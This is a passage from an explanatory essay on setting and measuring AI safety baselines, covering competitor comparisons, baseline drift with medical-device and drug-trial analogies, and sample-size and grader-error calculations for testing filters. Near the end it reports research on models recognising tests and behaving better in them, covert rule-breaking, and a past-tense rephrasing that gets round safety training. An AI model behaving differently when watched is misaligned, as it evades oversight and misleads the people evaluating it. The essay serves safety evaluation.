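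The case for comparing a model with those already available seems strongest for security against theft. A thief gains little from stealing a model that is no better than one they can download for free, and the free model can't be recalled. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice appears to permit this comparison for security, but leaves it unclear whether a company may also compare itself with competitors when it sets safeguards against misuse or accidents.

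To use the argument for those safeguards, a company would have to establish three things:

1. The competitor's model really has the dangerous capability.
2. The competitor's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies find the first of these difficult even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model was capable enough to require them. A competitor's published results may come from different tests, or be incomplete or exaggerated. If the company overestimates how dangerous the other model is, it will lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

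Weak safeguards are also hard to recognise from outside. A competitor may keep some of its protections secret, and testing the finished product may not reveal them all. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, so a missing filter is weak evidence that a competitor's system is less protected. Williams and colleagues found that the companies' policies don't explain how they would make either judgement. The companies also have a commercial reason to rate their own safeguards above their competitors'.

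Even with perfect information about the competitor, the company would still have to determine how lowering its safeguards would affect total risk. For the developers' argument to hold for misuse, Williams and colleagues say, attackers would have to know that the competitor's model is riskier and be able to switch to it easily. Suppose the company's safeguards stop 100 would-be attackers a year, and 70 of them then get equivalent help from the competitor. The safeguards still keep the other 30 from getting that help, and lowering them would remove this protection. The argument works only if nearly everyone switches, and some attackers will use the best-known product.

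Attackers must also gain nothing from combining the two models. If one is good at planning and the other at writing code, an attacker may be able to do things with both that they couldn't do with either alone. The second unprotected model can then add more risk than it would pose alone, even if it is no more capable than the first.

For accidents, the number of users matters more than what attackers can find elsewhere. Suppose a company's assistant and its competitor's each handle 100,000 conversations a month. The company's gives harmful health advice in 2 per 1,000 conversations and the competitor's in 5 per 1,000, for a total of 700 a month. If the company lowers its safeguards to the competitor's level, the total rises by 43 per cent to 1,000. The company's assistant is still no worse than its competitor's, but that does not protect the users who receive the harmful advice.

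The argument is weaker still for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. If each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent. It could be higher if escaped models helped each other.

For most risks, the evidence that would justify lowering a safeguard therefore cannot be obtained, though perhaps it can for theft of a model that is no better than a free one. A comparison with a competitor's model is useful in a safety report, but if a certificate relied on that comparison alone, the least careful company in the market could set the standard for the rest.

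### The clauses in 2026

Both companies have published new documents since the GovAI brief. OpenAI's clause has probably survived. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, it said that the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still used that framework's thresholds, reporting preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Neither announcement confirms that the clause's wording is unchanged.

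Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, does not contain the old clause. But the reasoning behind the clause has become more important. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

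The new policy puts some limits on the comparison. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists measures that Anthropic has promised to keep regardless of what its competitors do, including filters, access controls and security for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

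If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must publish what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards and explain how this affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The old clause, as Williams and colleagues quote it, required no such analysis, so outsiders should now see more easily when Anthropic relies on this comparison. But approval remains inside the company, and Anthropic promises outside review only in certain cases.

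The policy also uses more than one baseline. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks what a well-resourced team could do with the model that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, and gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". This is a pre-AI baseline in Alaga and Chen's sense. The decision to go ahead may then rest partly on a post-AI baseline, which compares the model with current competitors. Using both is reasonable as long as each is used only for the question it was chosen to answer, because the 2023 comparison can reveal a danger that the post-AI comparison would hide.

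Anthropic has also committed to raising its standards in response to competitors. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay its own models until it can. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a release. These commitments depend on the same information about other companies as the old clause, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough to know whether they apply.

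## Keeping the baseline from drifting

A baseline that suits the question today can stop suiting it within a year or two. This baseline drift happens in two ways, which need different remedies. The world may change while the baseline stays fixed, or each newly approved system may replace the last one as the baseline, so that small permitted increases in risk add up.

### A fixed baseline in a changing world

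Suppose a filter cut a chat assistant's harmful answers from 4 to 2.8 per 1,000 conversations when it was certified. Two years later the rate is still 2.8, and the company says the filter still prevents 1.2 harmful answers per 1,000. That is true only if the assistant would still give 4 without the filter. If the company has retrained the underlying model, the unfiltered rate might now be 3, and the filter would prevent only 0.2. The unfiltered rate might instead have risen to 6 because attackers found better tricks, in which case the filter would prevent 3.2. New users and new tasks can also change the unfiltered rate.

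Medical statisticians have a similar problem. When a trial compares a new drug with an existing one without a placebo group, researchers use older trials to estimate how much better than a placebo the existing drug is. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* warns that this advantage may have shrunk since the last placebo trial, a shrinkage it calls "placebo creep".

### Small steps from a moving baseline

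Now suppose a regulator lets each new version of the assistant carry up to 5 per cent more risk than the version before it. Some tolerance is reasonable in a single comparison, since no test can show that two systems are exactly equal. But if the company uses the whole allowance every time, the risk of the tenth successor, as a multiple of the original's, is

**1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63**

That is 63 per cent above the original, although every approval was correct under the rule. By the fifteenth successor the risk has more than doubled. If the regulator had compared each version with the original instead, the tenth could have been at most 5 per cent riskier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of such growth. It recommends comparing with an appropriate base case to decide whether an increase is "minimal", but this keeps the total increase over ten versions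 minimal only if the base case stays the same.

The 63 per cent figure is a worst case. If new versions are safer than their predecessors about as often as they are riskier, the changes roughly cancel out. The baseline drifts when something pushes most of the changes in the same direction. Commercial incentives may do this, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so a company with a 5 per cent margin may decide to use it. Medicine has relied on chains of comparisons for decades, and its record gives some idea of how often they drift.

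### Chains of medical devices

Nearly all medical devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate, and rarely has to provide clinical evidence of its own. The predicate usually reached the market the same way. The chain of predicates eventually ends at a device from before 1976, when manufacturers didn't have to prove that their devices were safe or effective.

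In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Surgeons implant these meshes to repair soft tissue. The typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. Together the meshes had 400 different ancestors, and 97 per cent of those descended from six meshes sold before 1976. Only one of the new meshes cited a pre-1976 device directly.

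Manufacturers had recalled three of the ancestors for flaws in design or materials, after they had been on sale for up to five years. By then other manufacturers had used them as predicates, and 12 of the 74 new meshes with known predicates descended from at least one of the three. The 12 may not share the flaws, since a later manufacturer may have changed the faulty part. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) provides more direct evidence. Devices whose predicates had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one themselves (likely range 3.6 to 11.4).

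A device's purpose can also change along the chain. *Left to Their Own Devices* gives an example in which a kit that screened for illicit drugs was the predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software was the predicate for a test that identifies where a cancer began. All three use a computer program to compare samples with a database.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, found 50 devices under 15 FDA product codes in the ancestry of one surgical robot. They also describe a hip implant that combined three features from separate predicates and went on sale without clinical testing. The manufacturer later had to recall it because it shed particles. The comparisons had covered each feature separately but not the combination. A research brief from the University of Minnesota reports that devices citing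 several predicates were more likely to be recalled.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg, however, say that laboratory testing controls small-scale drift in most cases. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* compared the wording of device records and found signs that the standard for equivalence has not changed since 2003. But a constant standard can still produce drift, as the 5 per cent rule does. The 510(k) studies show that a long chain of devices can lose its connection to any original evidence of safety, but they did not measure risk at each step, so they do not show that each generation is more dangerous than the last.

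To improve the choice of predicates, the FDA issued draft guidance in 2023 that recommends, among other things, predicates that meet or exceed expected safety and have no design-related recall. An FDA agenda lists this guidance as "Under Construction", and RAPS (2025) reported in December that the manufacturer Abbott wanted the agency to withdraw the draft. The EU's AI code provides a partial safeguard by requiring any reference model newer than the code to have completed the full risk assessment.

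### When successive drug trials drift

Drug researchers often compare a new treatment with an existing one in a non-inferiority trial, using the kind of tolerance described earlier. They call the possible loss of benefit over many such trials "bio-creep".

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials, 1,000 times for each set of assumptions. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo. Each of the next ten tested whether a new drug kept at least half the benefit of the current standard drug.

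Drift was rare as long as each drug's true effect stayed constant. In the case reported in most detail, the new drugs were on average somewhat weaker than the first, but an ineffective drug was approved in only 0.6 per cent of runs and a harmful drug in none. Most approved drugs had also looked better than the standard in their trials, so the tolerance caused little drift.

The results were worse when the drugs' effects declined. In this version, the share of patients whom the drugs could help fell steadily from 95 to 45 per cent over the 11 trials, as might happen if patients who already had a good treatment stopped volunteering. Ineffective drugs were then approved in up to 16.3 per cent of runs and harmful ones in up to 4.9 per cent. Much larger trials only reduced the 16.3 per cent to 10.2 per cent. Both kinds of drift contributed, because the drugs now helped fewer patients and the chain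 of trials still used an outdated estimate of the standard drug's benefit. The runs that went wrong had often started with an overestimate of the first drug's effect, and the first ineffective drug typically appeared around the ninth trial.

*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) found that the risk may be great even when effects stay constant. It counted drugs as failures if they lost a meaningful part of the standard's benefit, which matters for something like an antibiotic for pneumonia, whereas Everson-Stewart and Emerson's earlier simulation counted drugs that were little or no better than a placebo. The 2015 definition seems better for AI, because a filter that is still better than no filter may be much worse than the filter it replaced.

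The tolerances in real trials are often wide. Gladstone and Vach examined 174 trials in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014). They had to assume what share of the treatments entering such trials are worse than the existing one. If 69 per cent are worse, a treatment that passed the median trial still had a 56 per cent chance of being worse, though perhaps only slightly. If half are worse, the trials reduced that share to 36 per cent on average.

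Careless trials make drift more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 per cent of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting the new one can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent, because the two groups become more alike. Similarly, AI testers who aren't skilled enough to break either of two models will report that the models are equally safe.

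### Static and marginal baselines for AI models

AI developers face the same choice between a fixed baseline and a moving one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) comes from an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It compares a static approach, where a developer sets risk thresholds at one date and never adjusts them, with a marginal approach, which works like the post-AI baseline described earlier.

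The forum concedes that the marginal approach can let small increases in risk build up, which it calls "risk creep", and that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. But it also objects to the static approach. A static baseline could handicap a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, and developers may be unable to keep to one without common standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

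The handicap is a real problem. If one company measures its models against 2023 and its competitor measures against today's market, only the first may have to delay a release, and Anthropic's objection to pausing alone then applies. That matters for deciding what a company should have to do about a risk, but the fixed baseline still measures that risk just as well. A company can publish the comparison with 2023 and argue separately that it should be allowed to release the model. The forum's members also have an interest in this question, since they would bear the handicap.

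The objection about changing threats does concern measurement. In the earlier laboratory example, 4 per cent of volunteers succeeded with only a search engine and textbooks. If better laboratory kits raised that to 7 per cent, a comparison with the old figure would wrongly attribute the extra three percentage points to the AI model.

One solution the forum mentions is for developers to commit to safeguards as strict as the industry's current baseline, and to share enough information to make this possible. That would keep a company from falling behind its competitors, but safeguards could still weaken across the whole industry.

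### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to stop the baseline from drifting is to compare every new version with the same fixed reference, or anchor. In a discussion of migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends tying tolerances at least partly to the older drug's original placebo trials, rather than only to a later comparison between two drugs. Testing against the anchor also takes fewer test cases than controlling every step. To keep the total increase over ten versions to 5 per cent by controlling each step, a regulator could allow only about 0.5 per cent per step, and ruling out an increase a tenth as large takes roughly 100 times as many test cases. Apart from the handicap, the drawback of an anchor is that it becomes less relevant every year.

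The 2015 simulation study recommends comparing new treatments with the best one available. This makes the standard stricter whenever a better treatment appears, but the treatment with the best results may owe them partly to luck.

A concurrent comparison group accounts for changes in the world, because both systems face the same users and attackers at the same time. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* uses this idea to find how short a course of treatment can be. Shortening the course a little in each trial risks bio-creep, which researchers can avoid by testing all the lengths in one trial. The company could switch off its filter for a random 1 per cent of conversations, but the people in those conversations would lose its protection. Doctors object to placebos for the same reason when a proven treatment exists, which is why they run non-inferiority trials. Testers can instead run both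 systems side by side in a laboratory, which exposes nobody to harm but leaves out the behaviour of real users.

A regulator can also reset the anchor on a schedule, perhaps every three years, and publish its reasons. This keeps the comparison relevant, but it can hide earlier increases in risk. If risk has risen by 20 per cent since the first anchor was set, that higher level becomes the new baseline. To keep counting the increase, the regulator can test the old and new anchors together and add the difference to a running total. A known reset date also gives companies a reason to hold back improvements until just afterwards, so that the new anchor is easier to match.

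Engineers who verify energy savings keep the old baseline but correct it for changed conditions:

**savings = baseline use − current use ± adjustments**

Suppose an office building used 1,000 megawatt-hours in the year before its owner added insulation and 900 in the year after. If the second winter was colder, and the building would have used 1,080 without insulation, the insulation saved 180 rather than 100, but if the winter was milder and the building would have used 920, the insulation saved only 20.

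A reviewer can adjust the assistant's baseline for the number of conversations in much the same way. Attackers' skill is harder to adjust for because, unlike temperature, it has no direct measure. Without one, whoever chooses the adjustment can determine the result, since every unit added to the baseline adds a unit to the claimed safety improvement. The rule should therefore state in advance which changes justify an adjustment and which records will be used to measure them.

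### Why an AI anchor is hard to keep

A drug company can make a 20-year-old drug again from its formula, but an AI company may retire a model after a year or two, and outsiders then can't test it. To preserve the baseline, the company has to save the model along with its filters, standing instructions and tools, because its risk depended on all of them, and keep everything working on newer computers. It also has to protect them from theft, especially if the old model had weaker safeguards. A model that anyone can download is easier to keep as a fixed reference point, though it may have little in common with the company's own product.

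The grader can change as well. Testers often use another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and they may replace it with a better one. Suppose the new grader marks 5 per cent of the new model's answers as harmful and would have marked 6 per cent of the anchor's. The new model is safer, but it would look riskier if the old grader had marked only 4 per cent of the anchor's answers and testers compared the new result with that figure. If they kept the anchor's answers, they can easily correct this by grading them again with the new grader.

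Leaked test questions are harder to deal with. They may end up in the training data of later models, which can learn to refuse those exact requests and still help with similar ones. Suppose the anchor gives real help with 6 per cent of the dangerous requests on both the old test and a new one. The new model helps with 2 per cent of the old requests but 9 per cent of the new ones, so only the new test shows that it is riskier. Testers therefore need fresh, private questions, and have to put them to both models because the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. They can't do that if the company has kept only the anchor's old scores.

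Without a working anchor, the company has to piece the comparison together from tests it ran while each old model was still in service, and the errors in those tests add up. If each test has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and the errors are independent, a chain of ten has a margin of about 9.5 points (3 × √10). That is too wide to enforce a 5-point tolerance, even if the company ran every test well. Ignoring this uncertainty makes matters worse. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson left out the uncertainty about the standard drug's benefit, ineffective drugs won approval in as many as 48 per cent of their simulated chains.

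## Measuring the difference

Once a company has a baseline, its testers need a comparison in which only the safety measure differs. An output filter is the easiest case because testers can switch it on and off. Most of the comparison designs also work for training, access limits or human review.

### Study designs, from strongest to weakest

Random assignment is the strongest design. The company randomly gives some users the assistant with the filter and the rest the assistant without it, then compares the harm in the two groups over the same weeks. Both groups have roughly equal numbers of careful users, reckless users and skilled attackers, and the margin of error allows for chance differences. The comparison also includes whatever people do in response to the filter.

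It is better to randomly assign users than conversations. If each conversation is assigned separately, someone whose request the filter blocks can start again and may land in the unfiltered group. The harm then counts against the version without the filter, which exaggerates the filter's benefit. But one person's conversations resemble each other, so ten from the same user carry less information than ten from different users. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *k* is the number of conversations per user and *r* is the correlation between them. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, the company needs 45 per cent more conversations.

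Random assignment can still miss what happens once everyone has the filter. While half the users have no filter, attackers have less reason to look for ways around it, and some will open new accounts until they get the unfiltered version. The design also withholds protection from the comparison group. A company that already planned to introduce the filter gradually can avoid most of that objection by choosing at random who gets it first.

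An output filter also allows a much cheaper design, because it acts on an answer that the model has already written. Testers grade each answer and record whether the filter would block it. They are scoring the same output before and after filtering, so differences between users or weeks can't affect the result. However, this paired design assumes that blocked users give up. Suppose the filter blocks a third of severe answers, and everyone it blocks tries once more, with the same chance of being blocked. Only one in nine of the people who would have received a severe answer is blocked both times, so the real reduction is 11 per cent, although the paired score is still 33 per cent.

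Training changes the answer, so testers can't score one output twice. Instead, they can give two models the same requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers remove identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. This tests only one answer per conversation, and the user's earlier messages were responses to the old model.

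A concurrent comparison without random assignment is weaker because the groups may have differed from the start. The company might turn the filter on in Ireland and leave it off in Denmark. If severe answers fall from 50 to 30 per 100,000 conversations in Ireland and from 40 to 36 in Denmark, the Irish rate ends up 6 lower, but it began 10 higher. A better estimate subtracts Denmark's fall from Ireland's:

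**(50 − 30) − (40 − 36) = 16 per 100,000**

This assumes that the Irish rate would also have fallen by 4 without the filter. A new trick that spreads only among English-speaking users would make that assumption false. When customers choose whether to have the filter, the groups are even less alike, because the customers who ask for it are probably more careful.

A before-and-after comparison has no second group, so it can't separate the filter's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Those other effects can be large. When Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT, the typical variation during the life of one model was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of that variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions, but a before-and-after comparison would include the effects of those changes too.

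### One range, three places to draw the line

Each of these designs produces an estimated difference and a likely range around it. The three kinds of requirement described earlier differ only in the threshold the whole range must clear: zero for "better", the required improvement for "better by a margin", and the tolerance, on the harmful side of zero, for "no worse".

*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) requires testers comparing two AI models to choose the tolerance beforehand, based on what difference would matter in practice. Someone who has already seen that the new model might be 4 points worse can usually find a reason to accept a 5-point tolerance.

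### How many conversations a test needs

Consider an invented assistant that gives 42 severe responses per 100,000 conversations without its filter and 28 with it. The filter prevents a third of them. For harms this rare, the number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(1 − m)² × p₀ + p₁] ÷ [(1 − m) × p₀ − p₁]²**

Here p₀ is the rate without the filter, p₁ is the rate with it, and m is the reduction the company has to exceed, as a share of p₀. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5 per cent significance level, which means the test would give a false positive 5 per cent of the time if the filter made no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, which is the chance of passing if the assumed rates are correct.

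To show any improvement, m is zero:

**n = 7.85 × (0.00042 + 0.00028) ÷ (0.00014)² ≈ 280,000**

The company could expect about 118 severe responses in the unfiltered group and 78 in the filtered one. To show an improvement above 20 per cent, m is 0.2:

**n = 7.85 × (0.64 × 0.00042 + 0.00028) ÷ (0.000056)² ≈ 1,370,000**

With the same filter, showing a 20 per cent reduction takes nearly five times as many conversations as showing any reduction, because the threshold is closer to the filtered rate of 28. A 20 per cent reduction from 42 puts the threshold at 33.6, which is 5.6 above the filtered rate, whereas a threshold of 42 is 14 above it. Halving this distance roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed.

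| What the company has to show | m | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 per cent worse | −0.1 | about 187,000 |
| Better | 0 | about 280,000 |
| More than 20 per cent better | 0.2 | about 1,370,000 |

The "no worse" standard is easy to meet in the first row only because the filter is much better than no filter. If a company replaced one model with another that was exactly as safe, with 42 severe responses per 100,000 from each, it would need about 4.1 million conversations per group to show that the new model was less than 10 per cent worse.

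An assistant with 100,000 conversations a month would take almost six months to fill both groups for the "better" test, and more than two years for the 20 per cent margin, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model. Regulators of automated vehicles have the same problem with miles driven. At 80 per cent power, one in five filters as good as this one would fail, so a failed test is poor evidence that a filter doesn't work. A company that runs enough tests can also pass by luck. If it tests ten filters that do nothing, the chance that at least one passes the "better" test is about 22 per cent.

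The paired design needs far fewer conversations because testers need only enough severe answers to estimate what share the filter blocks. If the true share is a third, roughly 100 severe answers are enough to show that it is above 20 per cent, and about 240,000 conversations would supply them. Random assignment would take 2.7 million conversations across both groups, but it would also measure how users respond to the filter. A company might therefore use the paired design first to decide whether the filter is worth a randomized trial.

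### Targeted sampling

Most of the effort in these tests goes into grading harmless conversations. Suppose a program that uses little compute can rank conversations by how risky the user's first request is, and the riskiest 1 per cent contain 80 per cent of the severe responses. In that pool, the rate of severe responses is 3.4 per cent without the filter and 2.2 per cent with it. Testers could show an improvement there by grading about 3,400 conversations per group.

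That result covers only the risky pool, which leaves out a fifth of the severe responses. To estimate the effect on the whole product, testers also have to grade a sample of ordinary conversations, then weight each pool by its true share of use. With the best split between the pools, they would grade about 13,000 risky conversations and 67,000 ordinary ones in each group, a total of 80,000 instead of 280,000. This reduces the grading, but testers still need 1.3 million conversations per group to get that many risky ones.

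Testers have to sort conversations by something the filter can't change, such as the user's first request. If they sorted by the assistant's answers, the risky pools with and without the filter would contain different kinds of conversation. Testers also need to weight the results from each pool to estimate the reduction for the whole product. If they report the risky pool's reduction as the product's, they assume that the filter works equally well on requests nobody recognised as risky, where it is most likely to fail.

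Williams and colleagues suggest the same method for rare failures that replaying ordinary conversations would miss. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of one million. They add that even a skewed sample won't reveal a failure that arises only when a new model gets abilities or tools that weren't used in the old conversations.

### Mistakes by the grader

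When harm is rare, even a very accurate grader can get the size of an improvement wrong. Suppose the grader recognises 90 per cent of severe responses and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Those false alarms add about 100 to the count per 100,000 in both groups. The measured rates are then about 138 without the filter and 125 with it, so a true reduction of 33 per cent looks like 9 per cent. If testers know both of the grader's error rates, they can correct for them:

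**true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. In this example, a false-alarm rate of 0.11 per cent instead of 0.10 would change the corrected counts by about 11 per 100,000, nearly as much as the filter's whole effect.

A more dependable remedy is for people to read everything the grader flags. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes how the developers of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model did this. An automatic rule had counted 6 harmful answers to 218 dangerous requests, or 2.8 per cent. The developers read all six and found only one real failure, or 0.46 per cent. In four of the other five, the model had refused in words the rule didn't recognise.

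Reading the flagged answers doesn't reveal harm that the grader misses. This matters most when the grader and the filter are built from the same AI model, because they probably miss the same kinds of harm. Suppose the filter blocks 14 of 42 severe responses, and the grader detects only 20 of the 42, including all 14 that the filter blocks. The measured count then falls from 20 to 6, a reduction of 70 per cent, when the true reduction is a third. Human graders therefore also need to read some unflagged answers, preferably from the risky pool, without knowing which version produced them.

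*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which tests ways to compare models' safety without an answer key, gives three sensible minimum requirements for a safety score. The score should respond to a known difference in safety, depend mainly on the model under test rather than the AI judge, and stay stable when testers repeat the comparison. A score that changes with the choice of judge can't support a certificate, though even a score that meets all three requirements can miss the harm that matters.

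### A randomised trial with an internet-only baseline

Researchers can use random assignment to study even dangerous capabilities if the task is a harmless stand-in. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience do work resembling the production of a virus. The 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They blocked AI tools for the first group, including the AI summaries in search engines. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

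The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the volunteers began, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 volunteers with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent range ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help might have cut the rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

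So the trial does not rule out that the models helped novices. Too few participants succeeded for it to support a certificate that AI raises novices' success rate by less than half, or even that AI less than doubles it. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed, which would have required about 75 people per group. At the success rate they found, detecting a doubling would take more than 300 people per group, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

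The researchers learned more from partial progress. In the cell-growing task alone, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They later pooled the tasks and estimated that people with AI were typically about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. These figures suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Getting further through a procedure also doesn't necessarily make someone much more likely to complete it.

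The trial measured marginal risk, meaning the risk AI added to a pre-AI baseline. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block such requests, so the trial did not test the effect of a safety measure. A third group with the classifiers on would have shown how much of the added risk they remove. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models and more practised users may do better.

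### Testing "no worse" on 200 tenders

In the contract-bid comparison described earlier, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* instead claimed to have shown that a human paired with an AI system was "no worse" than two humans. Its researchers, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, relied mainly on a gap of −0.2 percentage points. On the 200 synthetic tenders, the human-AI pair gave inconsistent assessments 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for two humans.

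The researchers report no margin of error for the gap. If the percentages are shares of 200 independent cases, the margin is about 3.3 points, so the AI arrangement could be anywhere from 3.5 points better to 3.1 points worse. At the unfavourable end, its inconsistency would be about twice the human rate. The true range may be narrower because both pairs assessed the same tenders, but calculating it would require the case-by-case results.

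The researchers also set a tolerance of 5 per cent, which they describe as a limit on the difference between the two arrangements, but they compared it with the AI arrangement's own rate of 2.8 per cent. This shows at most that the absolute level of inconsistency is below 5 per cent. The result would have passed with the right comparison too, because even 3.1 points worse is within a tolerance of 5 points. But that tolerance would let the rate rise from 3 per cent to 8 per cent, which few people would call "no worse".

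The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that the AI arrangement is probably at most about 3 percentage points less consistent on synthetic tenders. If two arrangements had the same true rate of 3 per cent, it would take about 4,600 independent cases for each to show that one was less than 1 percentage point worse.

### From the test to real use

A precise result in the laboratory may not hold once people use the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, calls this the evaluation gap. In one example, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about the same on standard tests as the more reliable models. In another example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got round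 a model's safety training. Any user can do this, so a tester who uses only present-tense requests would overestimate how much the training improves safety.

Models can also recognise tests, and may behave better in them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to tell test transcripts from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. Because the models were asked to make this distinction, the results don't show whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

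A safety measure can bias the comparison with the baseline if it changes how often the model recognises a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from covertly breaking rules. Measured misbehaviour fell, but the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because the models behaved better when they recognised a test.

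A hypothetical example shows how large that effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks it takes to be real and 1 per cent of tasks it takes to be tests. Before training it recognises 20 per cent of tests, and afterwards 80 per cent. Measured misbehaviour falls by about two thirds, from 8.2 to 2.8 per cent, although the model behaves as before in real use. Evaluations of a filter are less prone to this problem because the same model, equally able to recognise tests, writes the answers with and without the filter.

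Testers can look for signs that a model notices it is being tested by counting how often it mentions this in its answers or written reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares that count between safety tests and ordinary use. A much higher count in the tests is a warning, but the report acknowledges that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment. That decision seems right, and a certification body would need the same freedom to return no verdict.

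Replaying real conversations makes a test harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort transcripts, it classed at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The figure for replayed conversations was close to that for real ones. The replays also helped predict how misbehaviour would change after a release. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time.

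Predicting the size of the change was harder. The replays were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and in the worst case for GPT-5.4 the predicted rate was 1.7 instances per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2. The invented filter changes the rate of severe responses by a factor of 1.5, which is less than the average error. If the estimates for both versions were off by the same factor, the error would cancel in the comparison, but the company would have to check whether this holds for each kind of harm. Outsiders without private records do worse. Using a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

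A certificate based on laboratory results therefore needs a check after release, using the same grader and definitions of harm. OpenAI's method includes this step, and a certifier could make it a condition of keeping the certificate.

### Harms too rare to count

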